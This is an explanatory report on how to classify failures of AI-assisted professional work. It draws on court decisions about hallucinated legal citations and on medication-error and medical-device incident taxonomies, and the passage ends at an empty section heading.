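# Classifying failures of AI-assisted professional work from court sanction records

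## How AI errors reach a court and become public

Lawyers and people who represent themselves now often use generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request) to research the law and draft court documents. The software sometimes invents a court decision or attributes to a real one words that the judges never wrote, which computer scientists call hallucination. If nobody catches the error before the document is filed, a judge may write a decision about it. The sanction record consists of these public decisions, whether or not the judge imposed a penalty. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases for his public database by 23 November 2026.

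Court proceedings are public and lawyers face penalties for false claims, so their AI errors are much easier to track than those of most other professionals. There is also more to read about how those errors got past professional checks. Lawyers are not unusually careless, though. The Scientific American article *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that journalists, software developers, academics and government consultants have also let AI errors through.

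### Legal citations

A lawyer who tells a judge what the law is has to give a citation, which identifies the source, such as a statute, a regulation or an earlier case. Boston College Law Library gives its students the example *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), which contains the name of the case, the place to find it (volume 347 of the United States Reports, page 483) and the year. Lawyers often add the exact page they rely on and, for lower courts, the name of the court, as a library guide from University of Houston-Downtown explains. English courts number their own judgments, so [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin) is High Court judgment number 2435 of 2020, from the Administrative Court.

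Because the citation format is so rigid, the first check needs no legal training. A subscriber can type the citation into Westlaw or Lexis, the two big commercial databases, and retrieve the case. People without a subscription can use the free lookup on CourtListener, a website run by the non-profit Free Law Project. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the site's version for software developers matches citations against a database of more than 18 million. Not everyone knows that such sites exist. An appendix to the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) describes an English taxpayer who gave a tribunal nine decisions, none of them genuine. The tribunal had searched its own website and found nothing. She asked how it could be sure that the tax authority's cases were real, and the tribunal explained that the authority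 had supplied full copies and that anyone could read the judgments online.

A lookup shows only whether the case exists. If it doesn't, the lawyer has filed a fabricated citation. If it does, the filing may still quote words that appear nowhere in the case (a false quotation) or cite it for something it does not say (a misrepresented authority). Hicks notes that somebody has to read the case to find either of these errors. Even the existence check can mislead someone in a hurry. One citation in *Ayinde* carried a genuine judgment number, so anyone who searched for the number alone would have found a real judgment. But that judgment was about a charity's business rates, and the housing case the barrister had named did not exist.

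### From prompt to published decision

When preparing a motion (a written request to a judge) in an American federal court, an associate or paralegal may ask an AI tool to find cases that support the client's position or to write the argument. Sometimes the client does the research. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, an £89.4 million claim that the High Court of Justice decided together with *Ayinde*, the client had used public AI tools and legal search engines, and his solicitor relied on the results in a witness statement.

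The text then goes into a draft that other people edit. They can improve every sentence around a false citation without opening the case. Somebody is supposed to look up each authority and compare it with what the draft says about it, but law offices differ a good deal in who does this, and some have nobody. The law centre that instructed the barrister in *Ayinde* had no practice of verifying barristers' citations, because it had not occurred to the staff that a barrister would rely on cases that did not exist. An error that someone catches at this stage, before it reaches the court, is an interception, and it usually leaves no public trace.

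A lawyer then signs the document and the office files it with the court, usually electronically. The clerks who receive it do not check the law in it, so the next person with a reason to look up the cases is the opposing party, who wants to respond to them.

In *Ayinde*, the opposing side found the errors. On 4 February 2025 the solicitor for the London Borough of Haringey wrote that he could not find five of the cases cited in the claim. Two weeks later, after more searches, he wrote again to say that they did not exist. The claimant's lawyers replied on 5 March, dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors", and two days later the borough asked the court to make them pay for the wasted work. In *Al-Haroun* the court found the problem itself. A judicial assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.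 Many of the real cases did not contain the quoted words or did not support the argument.

An American judge who suspects such an error can issue a show-cause order, which requires the lawyer to explain why the conduct it describes did not break the rules. The lawyer answers in writing and often again at a hearing. These answers may be the only public account of who prompted the tool, who edited the draft and who thought someone else was checking, but they come from people trying to avoid a penalty.

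Finally, the judge writes a decision, which goes onto the court's public file. Commercial databases copy many of these decisions into their collections. Because some decisions quote the false citations in full, the databases now put a warning near the top and try not to link the invented cases to anything, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes. They learned to do this after *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely known case, in which the judge attached an invented opinion to his decision and the databases took in its text as if it were law.

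### The signing lawyer's duty

The American rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, predates the technology. It requires at least one attorney to sign every written motion, or the party personally if they have no lawyer, according to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*. Whoever presents the document certifies, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who sincerely believed a fabricated case was real, but made no reasonable effort to look it up, has therefore still broken the rule. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02* has almost the same wording for that state's courts.

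This duty is the same no matter who or what wrote the sentence. Except in unusual circumstances, the law firm also shares responsibility for what its partners and employees do. Lawyers often do not consider what signing means, according to *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025).

England imposes much the same duties through professional codes. Barristers and solicitors must not mislead the court and must put forward only arguments they can properly defend, and solicitors remain accountable for work others do on their behalf. In *Ayinde*, the High Court of Justice said these duties require lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' collection of judgments, before relying on them. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would if a trainee had done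 the work.

Some courts also require a disclosure or verification when a lawyer uses AI. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a notice on the first page of any brief that a lawyer prepared with generative AI. In New South Wales, AI-assisted written submissions must include in their text the author's verification that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant. Both examples come from *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales. The council's working group was not persuaded that English claims and defences need such a declaration, and it proposed no further rule for them as long as the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it.

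### What courts do about it

The mildest response is a warning or a public reprimand. The English judges said in *Ayinde* that a reprimand alone will rarely be enough when a lawyer has put false material before a court. Orders to pay money are more severe. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which the judge fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and still granted part of his motion. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record at the time.

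A judge can also remove the lawyer from the case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* covers a Massachusetts insurance dispute in which the judge found fictitious citations in three filings, removed the lawyer, and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. A judge can also throw out the argument itself. An English judge struck out an appeal by a former solicitor who had cited 25 nonexistent cases and never withdrew them.

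A lawyer's suspension from practice usually comes later, from a professional regulator or disciplinary body. The judge refers the lawyer to that body, which investigates separately and can suspend or expel them. Nebraska's highest court made such a referral in 2026, after a lawyer denied using AI and said he had uploaded a working draft by mistake. English courts can also begin contempt proceedings, which can lead to up to two years in prison, or refer the case to the police. They refer only cases of deliberate deception to the police and expect such cases to be extremely rare.

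### Which step failed?

A judge writing one of these decisions has to decide who is responsible for the filing, which is fairly easy because the filing is signed. A safety researcher instead wants to know at which step the false material got in, who could have stopped it, and what earlier test would have revealed the weakness.

The court's inquiry and the researcher's overlap. Under Rule 11, a judge who imposes a sanction must describe the conduct and explain the reasons, and English judges consider how the false material came before the court. Without these accounts, researchers would have little to study. But a court can decide a case without answering the researcher's question, as in *Ayinde*. The barrister denied using AI to prepare her list of cases or the claim. The judges thought that either she had deliberately included fake citations, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue.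 Either would have been contempt. They decided not to pursue contempt proceedings, partly because a summary hearing could not easily resolve the facts, and referred her to her regulator. Although the case is one of the best known in the field, nobody has established that an AI tool produced the errors.

The account of who did what also changed between the first decision and the second. From the documents before the first judge, a paralegal at the law centre appeared to have written the dismissive email of 5 March. The client then gave up his right to keep communications with his lawyers confidential, and the internal messages released as a result showed that the barrister had drafted the email, the supervising solicitor had approved it with a change of pronouns, and the paralegal had followed instructions. The High Court of Justice cleared her completely. Most clients have no reason to give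 up that right, so in many other cases the messages that would show which step failed probably stay private.

It helps to distinguish three things that can go wrong. A *model error* is false or distorted content that the AI tool produces. A *review failure* happens when a person or tool responsible for checking the content does not check it or misses the error. A *workflow failure* happens when the way people divided, handed over, resourced or approved the work let an error through or made one likely.

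The following invented case includes all three kinds of failure. A small firm gives a junior associate one afternoon to write a brief that would normally take two days. The associate asks a chatbot for a case about late rent deposits, and it supplies one that no court decided (the model error). The partner checking the brief reads it for style, looks up nothing and signs (the review failure). The firm has left the associate too little time to check anything and has never told its associates whether they or the partners look up the cases, so the associate and the partner each assume the other has done it (the workflow failure).

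The judge's order in this case would fairly place the partner's name on record, but it would not identify what to test. To measure the model error, an evaluator could put the same request to the chatbot a few hundred times and count the invented cases. That count would reveal nothing about the partner, so the evaluator could also insert a known fake case into a practice draft and see whether the partner marks it. To find the workflow failure, it might be enough to ask the associate and the partner separately who was checking the citations.

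## How medication-error research classifies incidents

Hospitals have dealt with this kind of problem for much longer than law firms have. A doctor writes the wrong dose, a pharmacist fills the order and a nurse gives the drug. Identifying the doctor's mistake is much easier than explaining why the pharmacist and nurse didn't catch it. Since the 1990s, researchers have sorted such incidents by how badly the patient was affected, the type of mistake, the stage at which it was made and what made it likely. A hospital can have good data on one of these and almost none on the others.

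### What counts as a medication error

In July 1995 the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, convened fifteen organisations, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American Medical Association and the national associations of nurses and pharmacists. The group became the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). One of its first acts was to define a medication error, and the FDA also adopted the definition. According to NCC MERP's *Two Decades of Coordinating Medication Safety Efforts* (2015), a medication error is a preventable event that "may cause or lead to" harm to a patient or the wrong use of a medicine, at a time when a professional, a patient or a consumer has control of the medicine.

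The definition uses the word "may", so an event can count as a medication error even if nobody is hurt. For example, an error has still occurred if a nurse notices at the bedside that a syringe holds the wrong drug and throws it away. Nobody has to be at fault in the usual sense either, because the definition also covers labels, packaging and drug names. Two vials that look alike can be part of the error.

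"Preventable" is harder to define. The council gives the example of a patient harmed by a normal dose of a drug that was unsuitable for that patient, which someone could have prevented. If a patient with no history of allergy has a severe reaction to penicillin, the drug has done harm without any error. Researchers call both injuries adverse drug events, but only the first is also a medication error. The council accepts that later research may show how to prevent some reactions that nobody can prevent today, so the injuries that count as preventable may change.

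### Severity, from A to I

Only about 1 in 100 medication errors in hospitals harms the patient, according to the review *Medication errors* (1996). A plain count of errors would therefore consist almost entirely of harmless ones. To separate them from the serious ones, the council uses an index of nine categories, which it revised in October 2022, as NCC MERP's *Types of Medication Errors* notes. These are the categories in the version by NCC MERP (2022), slightly reworded:

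| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have led to an error, but no error occurred |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm |
| D | The error reached the patient, and staff had to monitor the patient to confirm there was no harm, or step in to prevent it |
| E | Temporary harm that required treatment or a change of treatment |
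| F | Temporary harm that put the patient in hospital or prolonged the stay |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | Staff had to intervene to keep the patient alive |
| I | Death |

The person classifying an error can put it in a category for temporary harm, permanent harm or death if it may have contributed to that outcome, even without proof that it was the cause.

A flowchart by NCC MERP (2001) uses yes/no questions to assign each incident a letter. An incident is A if no actual error occurred and B if an error occurred but did not reach the patient. An error that reached the patient is I if it contributed to the patient's death. If it did not, the category depends on whether the patient was harmed. Without harm, the choice between C and D depends on whether staff had to do anything extra. With harm, the remaining questions are how long it lasted, whether it meant time in hospital and whether staff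 had to keep the patient alive. A missed dose counts as an error that reached the patient because the patient went without the medicine.

Suppose a doctor orders ten times the right dose. If the pharmacist spots it, the error is category B. If the nurse gives the drug and nothing happens, it is category C, and if a colleague then monitors the patient's heart overnight, it becomes category D. If the patient stops breathing and the staff have to resuscitate them, it is category H. The doctor's error is the same in each case, so the category depends on the drug, the patient, the colleagues and a good deal of luck, and it is a poor guide to how careless anyone was. Coders also do not always choose the same category. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* reports agreement, corrected for chance, of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect.

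The council also warns against using error rates to rank hospitals. Hospitals differ in their patients, in how they define an error and in how hard they look for errors. Staff at some hospitals also report far more errors than staff at others, so a high rate may simply reflect more reporting.

### Type, cause and contributing factors

The index does not record what went wrong, so in March 1999 the council released a separate taxonomy with standard headings and lists of choices for databases of error reports. Its eight headings are the patient, the event, the outcome, the product, the personnel involved, the type of error, its causes and its contributing factors.

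*Evaluating a Medical Error Taxonomy*, by Brixey, Johnson and Zhang, describes a taxonomy whose categories include type, cause, contributing factors and personnel. The type is the observable event, such as a missed dose, a wrong dose or a drug given too fast. Causes include poor communication, confusing drug names, bad labels and human factors. Contributing factors are workplace conditions. Under personnel, the coder records who made the original error and, separately, who carried it forward.

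A nurse on an understaffed night shift might misread a label and set an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein, to run too fast. The error type is wrong rate, the cause is the misread label, and the contributing factor is understaffing. A form with a single box would force the coder to choose one of these. One hospital could then file this kind of incident under "wrong rate" and another under "staffing", and their totals would not show that they had classified it differently.

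The separate fields also make large collections of reports more informative. Relias Media's *Dose, quantity errors top list of medication problems* describes 41,296 reports that 184 facilities sent to a national programme for the year 2000. The most frequent causes were "performance deficit" and failure to follow a procedure, which mean little more than that people did their jobs badly. The most common contributing factors were distractions, increased workload and inexperienced staff, which a manager can do something about.

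But a field is useful only if it offers suitable choices. Brixey and colleagues tried the taxonomy on 71 reports to the FDA about infusion pumps, all of which blamed user error. They could code a human cause in only about half of the reports, always as "performance deficit", and could record the causes of the rest only as free text. The reports were part of the problem. In 61 of them, someone had examined or tested the pump, could not confirm a fault and therefore blamed the user. Twenty-six recommended more training or another look at the manual, while just two acknowledged that the pump's design might have contributed. Brixey and colleagues object that "performance deficit" hides whatever led to the poor performance, so nobody learns how to prevent the next error. This objection seems right, and it would apply to any scheme with a category called "carelessness".

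Reports with little detail can still be classified. NCC MERP (1998) instructs users of its taxonomy to classify whatever information is available. Phillips, Beam and colleagues (2001) did this with reports of fatal medication errors that the FDA received between 1993 and 1998. Like anyone who codes court decisions, they had to work from other people's accounts.

### Where in the process the error happened

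*Medication errors* (Williams, 2024) divides the use of a medicine into prescribing, dispensing and administration. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) uses four stages: ordering, transcription, dispensing and administration. A doctor orders the drug. In transcription, someone, often a ward secretary, copies the order onto the medication sheet, and a nurse checks the copy. The pharmacy then prepares and delivers the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient.

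Their data came from two large Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (Bates, Cullen and Laird, 1995) reported the basic counts from the same project. The researchers followed all 4,031 adult admissions to 11 medical and surgical units over six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited every unit at least once a day, asked the staff about incidents and read each patient's record. Two reviewers then judged each incident independently.

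They found 247 injuries from drugs, of which 70 (28%) were due to errors. They also found 194 potential adverse drug events, errors that could have injured a patient but didn't, because of luck or because somebody caught them. Together that makes 264 preventable events. Some involved errors at more than one stage, so Leape and colleagues counted 334 errors in all:

| Stage | Errors | Share of all errors | Intercepted |
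|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 39% | 63 (48%) |
| Transcription | 40 | 12% | 13 (33%) |
| Dispensing | 38 | 11% | 13 (34%) |
| Administration | 126 | 38% | 2 (2%) |

Doctors and nurses made about the same number of errors, but colleagues caught nearly half of the ordering errors and almost none of the administration errors. This is mostly because a pharmacist and a nurse handle an order after the doctor and can notice that a dose looks wrong, while only the patient comes after the nurse. Nurses caught 55 of the 63 intercepted ordering errors. The true interception rate may be higher, because a doctor who corrects a telephone order before the nurse writes it down leaves no record of the error.

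These percentages often appear without their denominators, which causes confusion. The abstract of *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* gives interception rates of 48% for ordering and 0% for administration, while the companion paper gives 48% and 2%. The 48% and 2% are shares of all the errors at each stage, harmful or potentially harmful. Neither pair can refer only to errors that injured someone, since an intercepted error injures nobody. The 0% probably comes from counting each event once, at a single stage, instead of counting every error in it.

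The counting rule matters more for the 70 injuries. In the abstract, 56% of the errors behind them occurred at ordering, 34% at administration, 6% at transcription and 4% at dispensing, which fits a count of one stage per injury. Leape and colleagues counted differently. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, they recorded an error at ordering, at dispensing and at administration, because the pharmacist and the nurse had each had a chance to stop it. By that rule there were 87 errors behind the same injuries, 41 at ordering and 40 at administration. Whether ordering produced the most errors or only about as many as administration therefore depends on whether a missed chance to catch an error counts as an error. *Percent of medication errors occurring within the four stages*, a table that merges the two papers, gives ordering a share of "39-49%" without explaining the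 range.

The list of stages also affects where errors are counted. *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients*, a Japanese study, includes a stage for monitoring the patient after the drug is given, which had the most errors (39% of 398). The Boston researchers treated inadequate monitoring as a cause instead, and counted the 15 errors it explained under ordering or administration. Where researchers find errors also depends on how they look. Kaushal and Bates, in *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)*, note that two hospital studies placed about half of errors at ordering, while researchers who watched staff also saw many at administration. A nurse who gives the wrong drug without noticing can't report it, and the chart may look normal.

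### Active failures and latent conditions

Knowing the stage at which an error occurred does not explain why it happened, so researchers often use a model by the psychologist James Reason. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* identifies it as the most common model for sorting the causes of prescribing errors. Reason distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a nurse setting a pump too fast. A latent condition is an older weakness in the organisation, such as a confusing procedure, a gap in training or dim lighting where pharmacists fill orders. It can exist for years without harming anyone until it coincides with something else.

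Reason's well-known model represents an organization's defenses against accidents as a row of slices of Swiss cheese. As *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains, each slice is a safety barrier and the holes are its weaknesses, some active and some latent. An accident requires a path through the holes in several slices. A pharmacist's check is one slice, and a staff shortage at the pharmacy widens the hole in it.

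The main distinction among active failures is between bad execution and bad planning. In a slip, the person has the right plan but does something else. Williams's example is a doctor who means to write chlorpromazine, a drug for psychosis, and writes the more familiar chlorpropamide, a drug for diabetes. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as giving a patient a drug after forgetting that the patient is allergic to it. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan was wrong, perhaps because they never learned the right dose for an elderly patient. Reason has a further category, violations, for people who knowingly break a rule.

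The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. One doctor in the Boston study ordered 1 gram of the sedative lorazepam instead of 1 milligram. That doctor almost certainly knew the correct dose, so a lecture on lorazepam would probably not help, but an ordering screen that offers only sensible doses would. The lecture might help a doctor who did not know the dose. But the two orders can look identical on paper, and often only the doctor can say which kind of error it was.

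Researchers sometimes combine the categories. In *Tackling medication errors*, Guntschnig, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) applied Reason's scheme to 89 incidents that hospital pharmacists and researchers in Europe had collected, 65 from incident reports and 24 from their daily work. They attributed 30 incidents to latent errors, more than half of which were problems with technical resources, and 59 to individual errors. Of the individual errors, 8 were slips or lapses and 51 were mistakes.

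Guntschnig and colleagues include lapses of attention in their description of mistakes, and they count cases in which staff gave a drug to the wrong patient as mistakes. Many researchers would call those slips, so the ratio of 51 to 8 probably reflects the definition more than what happened in the hospitals. The study also classifies every incident as either a latent condition or an active failure, although the two normally act together in Reason's model. When an exhausted nurse picks up the wrong vial, for example, the exhaustion is a latent condition and picking up the wrong vial is an active failure.

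### The search for system failures

Leape and colleagues looked for both the immediate reason for each error and the system failure behind it. As soon as possible after each event, before memories faded, doctors interviewed the doctors involved, nurses the nurses and pharmacists the pharmacists. They promised that the answers would stay confidential and play no part in disciplinary proceedings, a promise that a lawyer answering a show-cause order does not get. At each hospital, a group that included doctors, nurses, a systems analyst and administrators then discussed the event and agreed on the immediate reasons and system failures.

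The researchers describe this as asking "why?" three times. In one example, an elderly patient falls into a coma. The first answer is that she received too much haloperidol, an antipsychotic. The second is that the doctor didn't know the right dose for elderly patients. The third is that the hospital had no good way of getting drug information to doctors when they needed it. In the researchers' experience, most investigations stop before the third question.

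The groups traced the 334 errors to 16 system failures. Seven of these accounted for 78% of the errors, and all seven in some way involved someone lacking information they needed. The most common were failures in spreading knowledge about drugs (98 errors, 29%), followed by failures in checking the dose and identity of drugs (40 errors) and in providing access to patient information (37). The next four were in copying orders, protecting against known allergies, tracking orders and communicating between departments.

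The allergy system at one of the hospitals is an example of such a failure. Up to six people could record a patient's allergies, in different parts of the record, and doctors had no single place to reliably find them. Staff were supposed to write the allergies at the top of every order sheet but rarely did, and even when they did, doctors sometimes ordered a drug the patient was allergic to on the next line. Pharmacists had to compare orders by eye with whatever allergies had reached their computer. About a third of the wrong orders got through, although everyone was supposed to check.

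The study also supports the decision to record types and causes separately. Of the 95 wrong doses, 29 came from a lack of knowledge about the drug, 17 from broken rules, 13 from faulty dose checks, 9 from slips and the rest from other causes. A campaign against wrong doses would therefore have to solve several unrelated problems. Lack of knowledge also led to wrong choices of drug and wrong techniques for giving drugs, so a hospital that fixed that one cause would prevent several types of error.

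Hospitals had until then relied on training, exhortation, rules and sanctions, all of which target the person who made the error. Leape and colleagues found nobody in the six months with a pattern of repeated, egregious errors, so there was no small group of bad staff to remove. Correcting one doctor's knowledge of haloperidol improves only that doctor's use of the drug, while a suggested dose on the ordering screen helps everyone who orders it. The American health agency AHRQ, whose predecessor helped to pay for the research, concluded in *System and equipment changes could reduce hospital medication errors* that hospitals should overhaul the system rather than punish staff. The Boston counts became a standard argument for computerised ordering and bar codes on medicines.

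Computer systems can introduce new latent conditions. In a later study of computerised ordering, potassium chloride accounted for 77 dose errors in one period and 101 in the next, but none after a redesign of the drug's ordering screens.

In 2011, NCC MERP also opposed criminal prosecution for errors in healthcare, arguing that staff who fear prosecution stop reporting errors, which leaves the unsafe system unchanged. Its statement does not cover criminal acts or questions of competence.

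### Doubts about systems analysis

The third "why?" has more than one possible answer, as Leape and colleagues admit. If a doctor orders too much haloperidol, one could blame medical education, the lack of dosing information at the moment of ordering, the pharmacy's failure to catch the dose, or the way hospitals assess what their doctors know. Each is a real weakness with a different remedy. The count of 98 errors under "drug knowledge dissemination" therefore depends partly on where the groups drew the boundaries of that system. The allergy system, the handling of disagreements and patient transfers stood out at one of the two hospitals, while staffing, the tracking of orders and the use of devices stood out at the other. The hospitals may really have been different, but the groups reached their conclusions by consensus, so it is hard to know whether another group would have made the same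 choices.

More generally, investigators may find what their theory leads them to look for. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* makes this point by comparing Reason's Swiss cheese model with a 1930s model that represents an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, most of which concern the person. The same investigator will tend to find a forgetful nurse when using the domino model and holes in the barriers when using Reason's, so neither finding is independent evidence that the model behind it is right.

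The method also has no comparison group. Patients in the Boston study received roughly 700,000 doses, and serious errors occurred in about 5 of every 10,000. The muddled allergy records were also there for the other doses. Measuring how much a weakness raises the risk would require comparing how often it was present for doses with and without serious errors. A count of system failures among errors can help researchers decide where to look, but it cannot rank the weaknesses by how dangerous they are.

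Leape and colleagues said that further research would have to show whether changes to systems reduced injuries. *Adverse event rates still high among hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that 24% of a sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 involved at least one harmful event. Drugs accounted for 39% of the events, more than any other cause. A well-known 1991 study had found only 3.7 events per 100 admissions. Hospitals have probably not become six times as dangerous, and the researchers behind the newer figures say, according to MDedge, that drug injuries are hard to measure and track. But there is no clear evidence that the total has fallen.

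The evidence for particular changes is better but uneven. In the reviews that Guntschnig and colleagues gathered, computerised ordering with built-in advice reduces medication errors, but there is no strong evidence that automated dispensing does, and the overall benefit of having a second person check the drug is uncertain. It therefore seems right to treat a system failure that an investigation finds as a guess about what to change, which someone then has to test.

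Leape and colleagues held that individuals must answer for the quality of their work, even though they argued that hospitals would prevent more errors by changing systems. A hospital can do both, for example by disciplining a nurse who falsifies a chart and also redesigning the chart.

### When the device uses machine learning

In 2023, researchers at Macquarie University in Australia applied this kind of classification to medical devices that use machine learning. They sorted 266 reports from the FDA's public database of device problems, covering January 2015 to October 2021, by their consequences and by the main problem behind each one. Two investigators classified the reports independently and then resolved their disagreements.

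The most common problem was with the data going into the device, which accounted for 218 of the 266 reports (82%). In 203 of those 218, the device had captured no data, usually because of a mechanical fault or some other breakdown. The other 15 involved images or readings with errors in them. Another 25 reports involved errors in the algorithm. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, so the 82% mostly reflects moving parts that jammed or broke in one X-ray machine, and it would be a mistake to apply it to chatbots.

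The researchers attributed 248 reports to the device and 18 to the way someone used it. Patients were harmed in 33 of the device reports (13%) and 10 of the use reports (56%), so harm was about four times as likely when the problem was one of use. This ratio is uncertain because there were only 18 use reports, and the researchers give a range of 2.5 to 7 times. The reporting rules probably inflate it as well. Manufacturers have to report malfunctions even if nobody is hurt, but they don't have to report misuse of a working device that causes no harm. Harmless misuse would then be missing from the comparison.

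In several reports, people used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". The heart's rhythm can be normal during a heart attack, and the device's label stated that it could not detect one. One person with a completely blocked artery took the result to mean that nothing was wrong and delayed going to hospital. The manufacturer called such cases use errors, but one could equally say that a device has a design problem if it shows "normal" to a frightened person with chest pain. The researchers classified the cases as problems of use, though they criticised manufacturers for dismissing the device's part in such events.

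In another report, someone planning a course of radiotherapy at home during the pandemic, apparently on a small laptop screen, clicked on the wrong function and moved the target. A reviewer later approved the plan without noticing the error, and the patient received a treatment in the wrong place. In Reason's terms, the case involved a slip, a latent condition (the small screen) and a failed check. The researchers' scheme allowed only one main problem per report, so the case counts as an error by the user, and the totals omit the reviewer's mistake.

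Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, count devices instead of reports, which avoids the problem of the mammography machine. They examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled, and checked which kinds of problem were on file for each. Usage problems were the most common among the recalled devices (12 devices), followed by software problems (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). Of the 31 devices with a usage problem on file, 39% had been recalled, compared with 4% of the other devices.

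This fits the Macquarie finding that use deserves as much attention as the algorithm, but the support is weaker than it looks. After adjusting for other features of the devices, Ren and colleagues estimated that a usage problem roughly tripled the rate of recall, with a range from no effect to more than a tenfold increase. They also write that problems of use most often "triggered" recalls, but their data cannot establish this, because a device with a usage problem on file may have been recalled for another reason, such as a faulty cable.

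## What the sanction record contains and leaves out

Almost everyone who counts AI errors in court filings relies on the database that Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. Robert recounts that Charlotin had been discussing the limits of language models in law, noticed how little data there was on hallucinations, and wanted to know whether they were a real problem. The database is well suited to that question, but it is much less useful for learning how an error got past the people who should have caught it, because it can contain only what judges chose to write about.

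### What counts as an entry

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions that discuss the use of AI more than in passing and in which the court or tribunal finds, or at least implies, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not normally enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, which he calls "a judgment call on my part". The collection leaves out false citations with no suspected link to AI and filings in which people used AI and nothing went wrong.

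An entry therefore need not involve a penalty. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and tallied its columns. Of the 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, 116 had a mark for a professional sanction and 158 had a dollar figure above $1. At least 313, more than half, had neither. Many entries are warnings or show-cause orders, and in others the judge only noted the fake case.

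A false citation doesn't prove that AI was involved, either. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. A lawyer admitted that two cases cited in a criminal appeal did not exist and that she had not checked them properly. She could not explain how they got there and denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court referred her for possible discipline without deciding where the cases came from. A different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved. Her denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't used, so the origin of the errors is unknown, as in *Ayinde*.

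### Growth and geography

Of the 2,334 cases in the database on 23 November 2026, 1,390 were from that year: 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. He may be right, but the fourth quarter was only a little more than half over, and he keeps finding older decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at 712, about 90% of them from 2025. The database now has about 940 cases from before 2026. Some of the added decisions may have come after the article, but probably not all, so the figures for recent months will probably rise too. Judges may also have become less inclined to write about a problem that no longer surprises them.

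About two thirds of the entries are American (1,492 of 2,184 in October). Charlotin says he covers the United States best because its courts make their information easier to get. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags decisions. He credits other people or organisations with 12 of the 50 consecutive entries for decisions dated 4 to 17 November 2025. One person supplied eight of those 12, and both entries from Quebec came from a single source. A country where nobody sends him cases could easily appear to have fewer than it does.

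### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers, so its full total greatly overstates the number of careless lawyers. In October 2026, 885 of the American entries involved only pro se litigants (people who appear in court without a lawyer), 587 involved a lawyer, and about 20 involved neither. The ratio of pro se entries to lawyer entries has stayed near 60 to 40 for at least a year. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used the database in February 2026 and counted 239 American cases of hallucination by lawyers. Two weeks later, eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) found that American lawyers were solely responsible for 257 of the 982 entries then in the worldwide list.

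People without lawyers brought 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 11% over the previous two decades, according to The Decoder. They make up a much larger share of the database than of the lawsuits, probably in part because they lack legal training and paid research tools. But pro se litigants also often face a professional opponent who will look up every case, which makes their errors more likely to surface. The difference between the two shares therefore does not show how often pro se litigants or lawyers make errors.

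A more basic reason to treat the two groups separately is also that usually nobody else reads a pro se litigant's draft and there is no office procedure to examine, while several people may have handled a lawyer's filing. Several people may also have handled the work of some other professionals in the database. The entries from November 2025 include an expert in Germany whose fee the court reduced to zero, and a judge in Colombia whose order the country's Supreme Court quashed because of false quotations.

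Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. Part of the increase surely comes from more AI use, and part may come from people starting to look for cases, since the database began only in 2025.

### Small firms and ChatGPT

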